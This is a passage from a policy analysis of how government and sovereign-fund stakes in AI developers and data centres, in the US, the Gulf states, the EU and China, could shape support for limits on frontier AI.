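David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objects for a different reason. He fears that public ownership would give the government too much control over AI, which it could use to watch citizens, rewrite history and enforce political conformity. He thinks conservatives should fear this more than a central bank digital currency. This matters for limits on frontier AI mainly because a government that used a company's models for surveillance would have a strong reason to keep them running. But a state can buy surveillance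 tools without owning the supplier, so refusing shares would give only partial protection.

The American Action Forum is more concerned about competition. It expects a government shareholder to favour its own companies, and those companies to use the government's board members to push for rules that keep newcomers out. The government would also have representatives on the boards of rival firms, which US law on interlocking directorates is meant to prevent. By this reasoning, a government with shares might willingly accept some limits, such as an expensive licence for frontier training that established laboratories could afford and their challengers couldn't. A test of whether ownership weakens regulation would therefore have to consider whom the rules hurt as well as how many there are.

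### Rules for holding a public stake

A stake in an AI company can make a government reluctant to limit AI in four ways: through money, the investing office, reliance and contracts. Kalash and others suggest rules for holding shares that might block some of these. None of the rules reduces reliance, which doesn't depend on who owns the developer, and they differ in how they affect the other three.

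Kalash's proposed separate fund would largely stop the investing office from interfering, because the fund's managers would have to lobby the regulator from outside. The financial motive disappears only if the returns stay out of the general budget, and Alaska's experience isn't encouraging, because its fund now helps pay for the state's ordinary spending. The separate fund would not affect contracts signed by other departments.

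**Suspending the government's votes** would block none of the four ways. It would answer Sacks's fear of political control, but a shareholder without votes still wants the share price to rise, and its officials can still lobby for the company. Commerce has already signed away most of its votes at Intel, yet Mallaby, citing the New York Times, says Lutnick called technology executives including Elon Musk and Tim Cook to urge them to consider Intel as a supplier. Suspending votes would also remove the check on the companies that Sanders wants.

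**No exemption from safety or liability law.** Kalash adds that companies should get no favoured contracts and no automatic rescue. Under these rules, the investing office can't win a waiver for its company, and the government makes fewer promises that a limit on AI could break. The government's financial motive remains, however, and can still influence rules that haven't been written yet, including many of the limits that governments might negotiate on frontier AI. For example, a government could refuse to discuss a compute cap without exempting any company from existing law.

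**Disclosure.** Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found 30 federal deals across at least four agencies and no official list of the deals. Stakes in private companies such as OpenAI would be even harder to track, because these companies don't file public accounts with the securities regulator. The 2008 bank rescue had its own inspector general, who reported to Congress quarterly, and Sanders's bill would require the commission to publish its votes quarterly. Disclosure makes it riskier for an investing office to pressure a regulator, but it doesn't remove the financial motive and may strengthen it by giving politicians a gain to boast about. Similarly, a register that included guarantees and purchase commitments would show the cost of breaking them but wouldn't reduce that cost.

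Disclosure can also expose conflicts of interest that a fund's own rules would not cover. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Sanders's bill would bar commissioners from owning AI shares, but the president, whose administration decides on release controls, could still own them.

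If the fund had to hold an index of the whole stock market instead of shares in single companies, the investing office would have no particular company to defend, so this rule deals with that office better than the others do. It would also reduce the financial motive somewhat. The big technology companies make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500, so a limit that cut their value by 30 per cent and left other shares unchanged would still cost an S&P 500 fund about 12 per cent. A worldwide index fund would lose less. The rule would not affect contracts. A fund that received laboratory shares would also have to sell them to buy the index, and Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, warns that government selling would push the price down.

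Bessent prefers to put the shares in Trump Accounts, which would take them off the government's books. Epoch AI calls this universal basic capital, in which people own the assets themselves, as opposed to a sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns them. The treasury would then have no direct loss if a limit on AI lowered share prices, and no government investing office would have a holding to protect. However, millions of families would own AI shares. Mallaby roughly estimates that 5 per cent of the twelve largest US companies involved in AI would come to just under $20,000 for each child. A politician who supported a limit would have to explain to those families why their accounts had shrunk.

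## Gulf sovereign funds and their computing deals

Three Gulf states already owned shares in AI laboratories while Washington was still debating whether to own part of one. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded. Qatar has shares in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia bought shares in xAI. All three are also investing in data centres at home, largely for American companies to use, and need American chips to fill them. A limit on frontier AI could therefore cost them money on both their shares and their data centres.

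### Shares in the laboratories

Abu Dhabi invests through MGX, a firm it launched in 2024 with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX gives the UAE more exposure to privately held AI developers than any other Gulf state has. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and also controls G42.

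MGX has invested repeatedly in AI laboratories. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, joined the next round at $965 billion, and bought more when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. MGX also co-led a $122 billion round at OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round at xAI, which has since merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX. An MGX spokesperson put the paper gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion at the 19 November closing price of $97.17. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Because the holding must be worth more than the gain on it, MGX lost at least $1.7 billion on paper that day.

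MGX's first fund closed in mid-2026 with $49 billion, but much of this isn't Abu Dhabi's own money. The emirate turned to outside investors (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*), who came from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). Abu Dhabi's financial centre also advertises more than $100 billion of AI capital, but half of it is a single fund, and the announcement is unclear about whether the money is held there or already spent (Dina, 2026, *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*). These totals are therefore a poor guide to what Abu Dhabi itself could lose.

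The Qatar Investment Authority, which manages more than $580 billion, has invested in three successive Anthropic funding rounds since September 2025, Zawya reports. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026 and now holds SpaceX shares instead of xAI shares, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026).

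| State and investor | Frontier developers | Computing at home |
|---|---|---|
| UAE: MGX, with G42 as builder | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Up to 5 gigawatts planned |
| Qatar: Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, xAI | $20 billion partnership with the investment firm Brookfield |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | xAI | 1.9 gigawatts targeted by 2030, over 6 planned in all |

### What is running

Most of the computing power the Gulf states have announced has not been built yet. The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Trump and the UAE's president launched in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The campus's first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

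The first 200 megawatts are due before the end of 2026. Hancock reports that the first Nvidia chips arrived in May. According to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Khazna, the G42-backed developer of the site, said in September that it was on track for the fourth quarter. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the 200 megawatts as expected. That would be a third of what OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was using in April.

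Humain is further behind. In September it was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion for Saudi data centres. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion a gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts Humain wants by 2030 would cost about $84 billion, so this first round would cover 3 per cent of the total.

American cloud companies own some of the Gulf's existing capacity. Amazon has data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region to customers in November 2026. MGX also owns data centres outside the Gulf. With partners, it bought the developer Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. It also plans up to 3 gigawatts of capacity in France with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which would get priority access.

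### Chips in return for investment

The UAE's deal with Washington links its investments in America to its data centres at home. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced US technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). MGX had become one of Stargate's first four investors in January 2025, four months before the deal. Under the plan, G42 would build the Abu Dhabi cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so American companies would largely control the machines on Emirati land.

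At first, the US government had to approve chip sales case by case. Fattah and colleagues report that in 2026 the Trump administration eased the rules, letting G42 and certain other companies buy advanced chips without approval for each sale. That removes a routine check, but the US government could tighten the rules again. Because chips age so fast, the UAE will also have to keep buying new ones. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, seems comfortable with this dependence, saying "We are not hedging" at a think-tank conference in May.

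This dependence makes the UAE unlikely to block a limit that Washington wants. If the US government backed a cap on training and asked its chip customers to join, the UAE would risk its chip supply by refusing. However, Emirati investment could make Washington more reluctant to impose an export control, whatever the UAE itself thinks about limits. An export control would cut off sites that American companies helped to plan and would run, and it would upset a government whose money is helping to build data centres in the United States.

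The UAE also lacks the separation between investor and regulator that Kalash recommends. In Washington the commerce secretary oversees both the Intel shares and chip export licences, but other departments can object. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon advises on national security, chairs the fund that owns the laboratory shares and controls the company that is building the campus. An official who thought frontier AI was becoming dangerous would have to persuade Tahnoon, who has the most invested in it. If persuaded, though, he could probably act faster than any American official.

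### Building during the Iran war

Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) describes these attacks as the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's services. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. In July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had struck them with missiles.

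Construction in Abu Dhabi continued, and the builders added protection for workers at the height of the war. Khazna said customer demand had not slowed. Reuters' sources expect the government to abandon the single campus after the first phase and spread the remaining data centres around the country. Some may be built underground, and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, may be built inside mountains. The plans include drone and missile interceptors. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

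The UAE's decision to keep building under missile fire is fairly strong evidence that it wants this project for more than its financial return. A fund that cared only about profit could have invested the same money in Texas. Soliman reports that Gulf officials described their AI plans to him as national projects of the highest priority, but officials seeking foreign partners in wartime would very likely have said this whether or not it was true. The redesign is stronger evidence than the decision to finish the first phase, because much of the money for that phase must already have been committed by March, while the government could still choose not to pay extra to scatter and bury the later phases.

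The data centres' intended tenants are less committed. OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus reportedly no longer carries the Stargate name. An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were carrying on almost as before, while others were waiting to see what happened.

### Could Gulf shareholders stop a laboratory from slowing down?

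Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change of mind to staff in a July 2025 memo that later leaked. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) quotes the memo, in which Amodei accepted that the investment would benefit "dictators" and give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. But he thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success, and he called access to the capital "a very large benefit". The Intercept judges that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited, since MGX invested late.

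A fund can have this kind of soft power without votes, because a company that expects to ask it for money next year has a reason not to annoy it this year. The danger is therefore greatest when a laboratory is short of cash, and Anthropic currently has plenty. Zinner reports that the company estimates it will keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, so it may well need outside investors again.

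Formal control is much easier to assess. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before listing, sets out five classes of share:

- Class A, the ordinary shares that the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N, which mostly belong to business partners, have the same financial rights and almost no votes. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, and both hold Class N.
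- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders. It has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects a majority of the board, currently four directors out of seven.
- Class E gives employees a vote on certain limited matters.

Even if MGX bought every Class A share on the market, it would have no say over the trust's four directors, and the founders would outvote it in electing the other three. The founders and trustees could disagree about safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. But an outside shareholder would not hold the deciding vote in any such dispute. Anthropic's suppliers have more power than outside shareholders, through contracts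 that set the conditions for financing and what happens if rent goes unpaid.

On 30 November, less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic is using the delay, of at least six weeks from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from advancing the models to safety-related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

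Anthropic, which is part-owned by Abu Dhabi and Qatar, slowed itself down, and if the funds objected, they did not prevent it. This counts somewhat against the idea that Gulf shareholders can dictate the pace of training. But the delay was only six weeks, Anthropic can reverse the decision whenever it likes, and it had just raised more money than it needed for the year. A voluntary delay is also not a limit. More telling is that Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and a month later it did.

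MGX may also have had little reason to object. It owns shares in Anthropic's main rivals, so customers who leave Anthropic during a delay may well go to another company in its portfolio. A rule that slows every laboratory at once is worse for MGX, because no other company in its portfolio would pick up the lost customers. In the same essay, Amodei proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on AI development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Gulf investors ever press a laboratory, they will more plausibly do so over its lobbying for such a law than over its own training schedule.

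Anthropic's rules don't protect OpenAI or SpaceX. OpenAI is the more worrying case because its revenue has grown more slowly than it planned, MGX has invested in it at least six times, and it is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus. An investor that is also the company's landlord and likely to fund its next round has several ways to influence it, even without votes.

### What a training limit would cost the hosts

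A cap on the size of training runs would probably leave Gulf data centres with plenty of work. Soliman's case for building there rests largely on inference, or running finished models for users. The round trip for a request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to a Gulf data centre, compared with 150 to 200 to one on the US East Coast. Users would still need that service if companies stopped training larger models, at least until demand for the existing ones levelled off.

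A limit that left the buildings empty would be very expensive. Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year to own and run a one-gigawatt site implies about $1.7 billion a year for the first 200 megawatts and more than $42 billion a year for the full 5 gigawatts. The estimate reflects American costs, which may not apply exactly in the UAE, and part of the total would fall on American companies if they own the chips or have signed long leases. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". The campus's electricity supply would also go unused. At full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

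A cap on the number of chips that one company may run would hurt the UAE more than a cap on training runs. If the cap applied to OpenAI, the company would have to choose between its sites in the United States and the one in Abu Dhabi, which looks easier to give up because it is within range of Iranian missiles. If the cap applied to G42, spreading the chips around the country wouldn't help, because G42 would still own them all. But moving data centres underground would make a cap harder to check from outside, because satellite images are one of the main ways that outsiders track construction.

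The Gulf governments also have economic plans that assume AI will keep spreading. Hancock reports that the UAE wants AI to contribute 40 per cent of its GDP by 2031 and Saudi Arabia wants 12 per cent by the end of the decade. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export industry. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase in Abu Dhabi could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. A US rule that kept those models from foreigners would defeat that purpose even if every chip kept running, so export controls probably threaten the UAE more than a ceiling on training would.

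### What Gulf governments have said about limits

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The two countries acknowledged this risk, but the declaration did not require them to limit anything, and they signed it before MGX existed and before Humain had bought any of xAI.

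Neither government seems to have taken a clear public position since then on a binding limit such as a compute cap. Their officials' recent remarks, like al-Otaiba's, have mostly been about building. Their silence on limits is hard to interpret. Saudi Arabia has spent decades in climate talks resisting agreements that threaten its oil sales, so it has the diplomatic experience to fight a treaty it dislikes, but no government has yet proposed a binding AI limit to it. The UAE may be waiting to see what Washington decides, which would be sensible because it buys American chips.

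## The EU's AI gigafactories and its AI rules

Unlike the Gulf states, the European Union (EU) had binding rules for frontier models before it put money into the data centres that train them. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Six months later the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced it would help pay for a handful of very large data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. Then in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing part of the Act. This looks like the pattern critics of public investment predict, but the EU has committed very little money so far, and the rules it postponed are mostly not the ones for frontier models.

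### How €200 billion became €1 billion

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. The plan then was for three to five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each, BeBeez reports. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts the sum announced for them at €20 billion.

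The EU had to change the law before it could fund gigafactories. EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, and a 2024 change to its founding law let it support only smaller "AI factories". EUbusiness dates the second change, which added gigafactories, to July 2025. The EU's member states adopted it as Regulation 2026/150 in January 2026. EuroHPC JU (2025) had planned to invite bids in the last quarter of 2025. Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported a postponement to early 2026, and the call opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites.

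| Sum | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| €200 billion | InvestAI's target for AI investment of all kinds |
| €30 billion | Hoped-for investment in the gigafactories |
| €10 billion | The public part of that, half from the EU and half from member states |
| €4 billion | EU money that depends on the next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034 |
| €1 billion | EU money committed under the current budget |

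Member states must at least match the EU's €1 billion, so the firm public total is about €2 billion, a fifteenth of the headline figure. Le Monde Informatique describes the larger sums as a target rather than approved spending.

### A promise to buy computing time

Regulation 2026/150 allowed the EU either to pay for part of the computing equipment or to promise to buy an equivalent amount of computing time, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. Guidance that EuroHPC JU published before the call would have let bidders choose between the two, but the final call offers only the promise to buy computing time.

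Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a consortium raises the money, builds the site and has it running within 18 months of signing. After a technical audit, the EU and one or more member states pay for a guaranteed share of the computing time for five years, at a price agreed in advance. The EU's payments can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, which includes chips, storage and networking but not the building.

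For a site with €3 billion of equipment, which is roughly what Epoch AI's cost breakdown implies for a €4.5 billion data centre, the EU would promise at most €510 million. Matching national money would bring the public total to €1.02 billion, or more if a state chose to buy extra time under the EU's subsidy rules. Only a large site could get €510 million from the EU, because the EU's ceiling is €500 million for a medium site and €1 billion for a large one. Only the first €200 million of the EU's share is firm.

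Because of the 17 per cent cap, the EU also seems unlikely to spend its full €5 billion. A large site would need almost €6 billion of equipment to receive its full €1 billion, but EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory costs €4 to €5 billion or more. If all seven sites had €3 billion of equipment, the EU could spend about €3.5 billion.

The EU has made a purchase commitment and owns no shares, so it loses nothing directly when AI companies fall in value. The consortium carries the risk of finding too few other customers. If EuroHPC JU signs the contracts in spring 2027, the sites have to open by autumn 2028 and the firm payments end around autumn 2033. The committed billion is about 0.5% of one year's EU budget.

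A ceiling on the size of training runs would barely affect these contracts. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the computing time in the first contracts is for ready-made AI services, such as finished models for public offices and small firms. The buyers can change the mix in later contracts, so they could shift from training models to running them without breaking a commitment. A limit that left the sites unused would be more awkward, because the EU would be undermining a business that had borrowed money partly on the basis of its contract with the EU.

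### The bids so far

EuroHPC JU first set a deadline of 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the deadline had moved to 3 December because no offers had come in. This is weak evidence of a problem, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. The next extension is stronger evidence, because the governments themselves weren't ready to put up the money. In a notice of 5 November on the page for its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budgets.

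Bidding for large sites closed on 3 December, and EuroHPC JU has said that it will select the winners in early 2027. The known contenders include:

- **Spain.** Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists the state technology company SETT, Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. In September it described the group as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Two months later Catalonia approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).
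- **Germany.** Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl.
- **Finland, Estonia and Latvia.** Nokia leads a consortium that wants to build next to an existing supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, according to Lockwood.

France also wants to host a site and has pledged €100 million. That would match the EU's first payment to a medium site but only half of its first payment to a large one.

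A member state can have a larger stake than the EU. If Spain's bid wins, Spanish public bodies will be the site's customer, the seller of its land and probably a part-owner.

Telekom is a less eager bidder than the list suggests. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that the company is spending nearly €250 million to double the number of chips at its sold-out Munich data centre. But its chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for bidding on a gigafactory because the tender promises too little use. Epoch AI's cost estimate supports his concern. At $8.5 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site, a large gigafactory of 150 megawatts would cost about $6.4 billion over five years, and the €1.02 billion in the example above would cover less than a fifth of that.

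### American chips and American customers

Someone else has to pay for the rest, and the obvious candidates are American cloud companies. EuroHPC JU lets them rent large blocks of capacity and exempts the services they run there from many of the rules meant to keep the sites under European control. Open Future notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of Europe's new data-centre space. The programme may therefore depend on the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce.

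EAIF (2026), which lobbies for European AI businesses, had objected to this in March. It wanted EuroHPC JU to reserve capacity for European users and to require prior approval for any others. The call partly met these demands. A public board must approve access for foreign entities that might raise security or strategic concerns, and bidders must show how they will widen their customer base over time.

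*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the chips will be American too. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European chips in the second phase but doesn't require them. It does expect a European-controlled software system within four years of opening. Because it depends on American chips, the EU, much like the UAE, has a reason to oppose export controls that cover it and little power to resist a training limit that Washington supports.

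### What the AI Act requires above 10^25 operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that Sanders's bill uses. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers don't need permission to cross the threshold, so it doesn't cap compute or otherwise limit development. However, the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal, which could serve as a release control.

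Gigafactories are clearly meant for models above the threshold. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists large-scale frontier training among their purposes, and operators must try to free up undivided capacity when public buyers need it for a very large training run. EuroHPC JU measures the sites in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run gets a third of that speed in practice, a medium site in its first phase, with 25,000 chips, would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in two weeks. A finished large site, with 100,000 chips, would reach it in three or four days, and would take about five weeks to reach 10^26, the size of a recent frontier model's training run.

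Once finished, the seven sites would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100 chips at their minimum sizes, about 3 per cent of what Epoch AI expects from Stargate, so they would not make Europe a rival to the American laboratories. Still, almost any ambitious training project at a gigafactory would produce a model that the Commission would have to supervise.

EuroHPC JU requires the sites to comply with the Act. Some of the services it wants to buy, such as tools for auditing AI systems, would help customers comply too, so the operators would have a small commercial interest in keeping the Act in force. The public board that approves foreign access also monitors who uses each site, including the blocks rented to cloud companies. The US Commerce Department has no comparable information about what Intel's customers do. However, the board screens users for security and strategic reasons, and it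 would probably need new powers to stop a European company's risky training run.

The Commission would be in an awkward position if a risky model came from an American company that rents part of a gigafactory. Ordering the model off the European market would hurt a tenant whose rent the site needs to cover its costs, and the EU would still be buying computing time there.

### Who runs the programme and who enforces the Act

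EuroHPC JU runs the tender and signs the contracts. Its members are the EU (represented by the Commission), 38 participating states and three private members, according to an information session for bidders. Independent experts help evaluate the bids and the member states have no role in this, which makes it harder for a government to steer money to a favoured company.

Inside the Commission, the separation is much weaker. The department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, oversees the EU's part in EuroHPC JU. It also contains the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and has a unit that promotes AI factories. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses of AI. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, answers for both the investment and the regulation, as Lutnick does in Washington. In November 2025 Virkkunen presented the proposal to postpone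 part of the Act, and two weeks later signed an agreement with the European Investment Bank to help get gigafactory projects ready for investors.

### Did the investment cause the delays?

The Commission's proposal, known as the digital omnibus, concerned the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The sequence was as follows:

| Date | Investment | Rules |
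|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Von der Leyen launches InvestAI | The Commission drops a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI |
| July 2025 | The Commission proposes the law on gigafactories | More than 40 European companies ask for a two-year pause; the Commission refuses |
| August 2025 | | Duties for general-purpose models start on time |
| November 2025 | | The Commission proposes moving the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 |
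| January 2026 | Member states adopt Regulation 2026/150 | |
| May 2026 | | Parliament and member states provisionally agree on the later dates |
| July 2026 | The call for gigafactories opens | |
| August 2026 | | The date the Act set for the Commission to start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models |

If the Commission had been protecting its gigafactories, it would have softened the rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because the sites exist partly to train such models. Those rules took effect on schedule, and the omnibus proposal did not change their enforcement date. The high-risk rules apply mainly to companies that build or use AI for particular purposes. Postponing them might slightly increase demand for computing, but that is an indirect way to protect a programme to which the EU had not yet legally committed any money.

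Worry about competitiveness explains both policies better. In September 2024 Mario Draghi's report for the Commission on Europe's economy called for more computing power for AI and lighter regulation of technology companies. A year later Draghi asked for a pause in the high-risk rules. Businesses wanted the same, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, which were among the companies behind the July 2025 appeal. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. The Commission's own explanation was that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance weren't ready. That was true, but it doesn't rule out the other motives.

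So the EU's experience so far is only weak evidence that investing makes a government less willing to limit frontier AI, because the two policies share a cause and the stake was close to zero when the Commission proposed the delay. The pressure could grow after 2027, when each site will have lenders, tenants and a host government, and the Commission will want another €4 billion for the sites. The 10^25 threshold is worth watching because the Commission can change it without passing a new law. A higher threshold might be a favour to the gigafactories or a sensible update as ordinary models come to need more computation, and it would be hard to tell which from the number alone.

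## China's state investment in computing power

China pays for AI computing through more channels than the EU or the Gulf states do. The central government runs investment funds and policy banks, state telecom companies build data centres, and provinces subsidise the electricity. Even so, one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. That gap probably influences Beijing's view of limits on frontier AI more than its investments do.

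### Funds, banks and telecom companies

The largest dedicated fund, known as the Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies. Its third phase started in May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan, about $50 billion. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and six state-owned banks supplied about a third of the money.

In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up another fund, for AI alone, with 60.06 billion yuan ($9 billion). Nearly all of that comes from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the two totals counts the same money twice. The AI fund has also spent slowly. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计*, a tally by the trade account 战投观察 (2026), could trace only about 5.4 billion yuan of spending in company registrations and public reports after 21 months, 9 per cent of the total.

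The fund's known stakes in the leading model developers are small. According to 葛 (2026), in *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目*, it put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek in a round that valued the company at 350 billion yuan, which works out to a 0.28 per cent stake. It paid 1.4 billion yuan for 1.14 per cent of Kling AI, a video generator from the short-video company Kuaishou, and joined a funding round at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

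| Source of money | Who controls it | Announced (yuan) | Spent (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase (2024) | Finance ministry and state banks | 344 billion | At least 60 billion committed, to the AI fund |
| National AI fund (2025) | Industry and finance ministries | 60 billion | About 5.4 billion traceable |
| China Internet Investment Fund (2017) | Internet regulator and finance ministry | 100 billion | 30 billion paid in by its backers; over a third of its investments are in AI |
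| China Mobile's fund (2022) | China Mobile, a state telecom company | 26 billion | Undisclosed; 58 investments |
| Policy-bank project capital (2025 and 2026) | Three state policy banks | 1,300 billion | All of it, but the AI share is unknown |

The policy banks handle far more money than the funds. They supply project capital, the owner's share that a builder needs before ordinary banks will lend. *2026年8000亿元新型政策性金融工具完成投放* (张 and 刘, 2026) reports that the three banks had paid out all of the 2026 allocation of 800 billion yuan by 28 October, and that the projects it supports will cost a total of about 11.6 trillion yuan. AI is one of the named priorities, but the banks give no separate figure for it. China Development Bank, for instance, combines AI with green industry, biomedicine and consumer projects in a total of 179 billion yuan. AI's share could exceed everything the dedicated funds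 have spent, or it could be quite small.

A separate programme, East Data, West Computing, covers the location of data centres. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, launched it with other ministries in 2022 to move computing from the crowded east coast to western regions with cheap land and plentiful wind and solar power. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the programme's target as 300 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second) of national computing capacity in 2025.

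The three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build many of the data centres and the networks between them. They pay from their own budgets, so the funds' totals exclude this spending. Local governments offer cheap land, vouchers for computing time and, in provinces such as Gansu and Inner Mongolia, discounted electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. There seems to be no national total for these subsidies.

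### What China has to show for it

The industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS in October 2026, according to 央视新闻's *工信部：推动“人工智能+制造”赋能新型工业化* (2026). If the ministry uses the 16-bit arithmetic usual in Chinese statistics, that equals about 2.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 13 per cent of the world total that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025. The figure includes privately owned machines, so it overstates what state money has bought.

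The ministry's total may also be too high. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, equivalent to about 0.7 million H100s. The rest of the total would have to be Nvidia chips, older Chinese chips, chips from Huawei's Chinese rivals, or machines that were counted but mostly don't exist.

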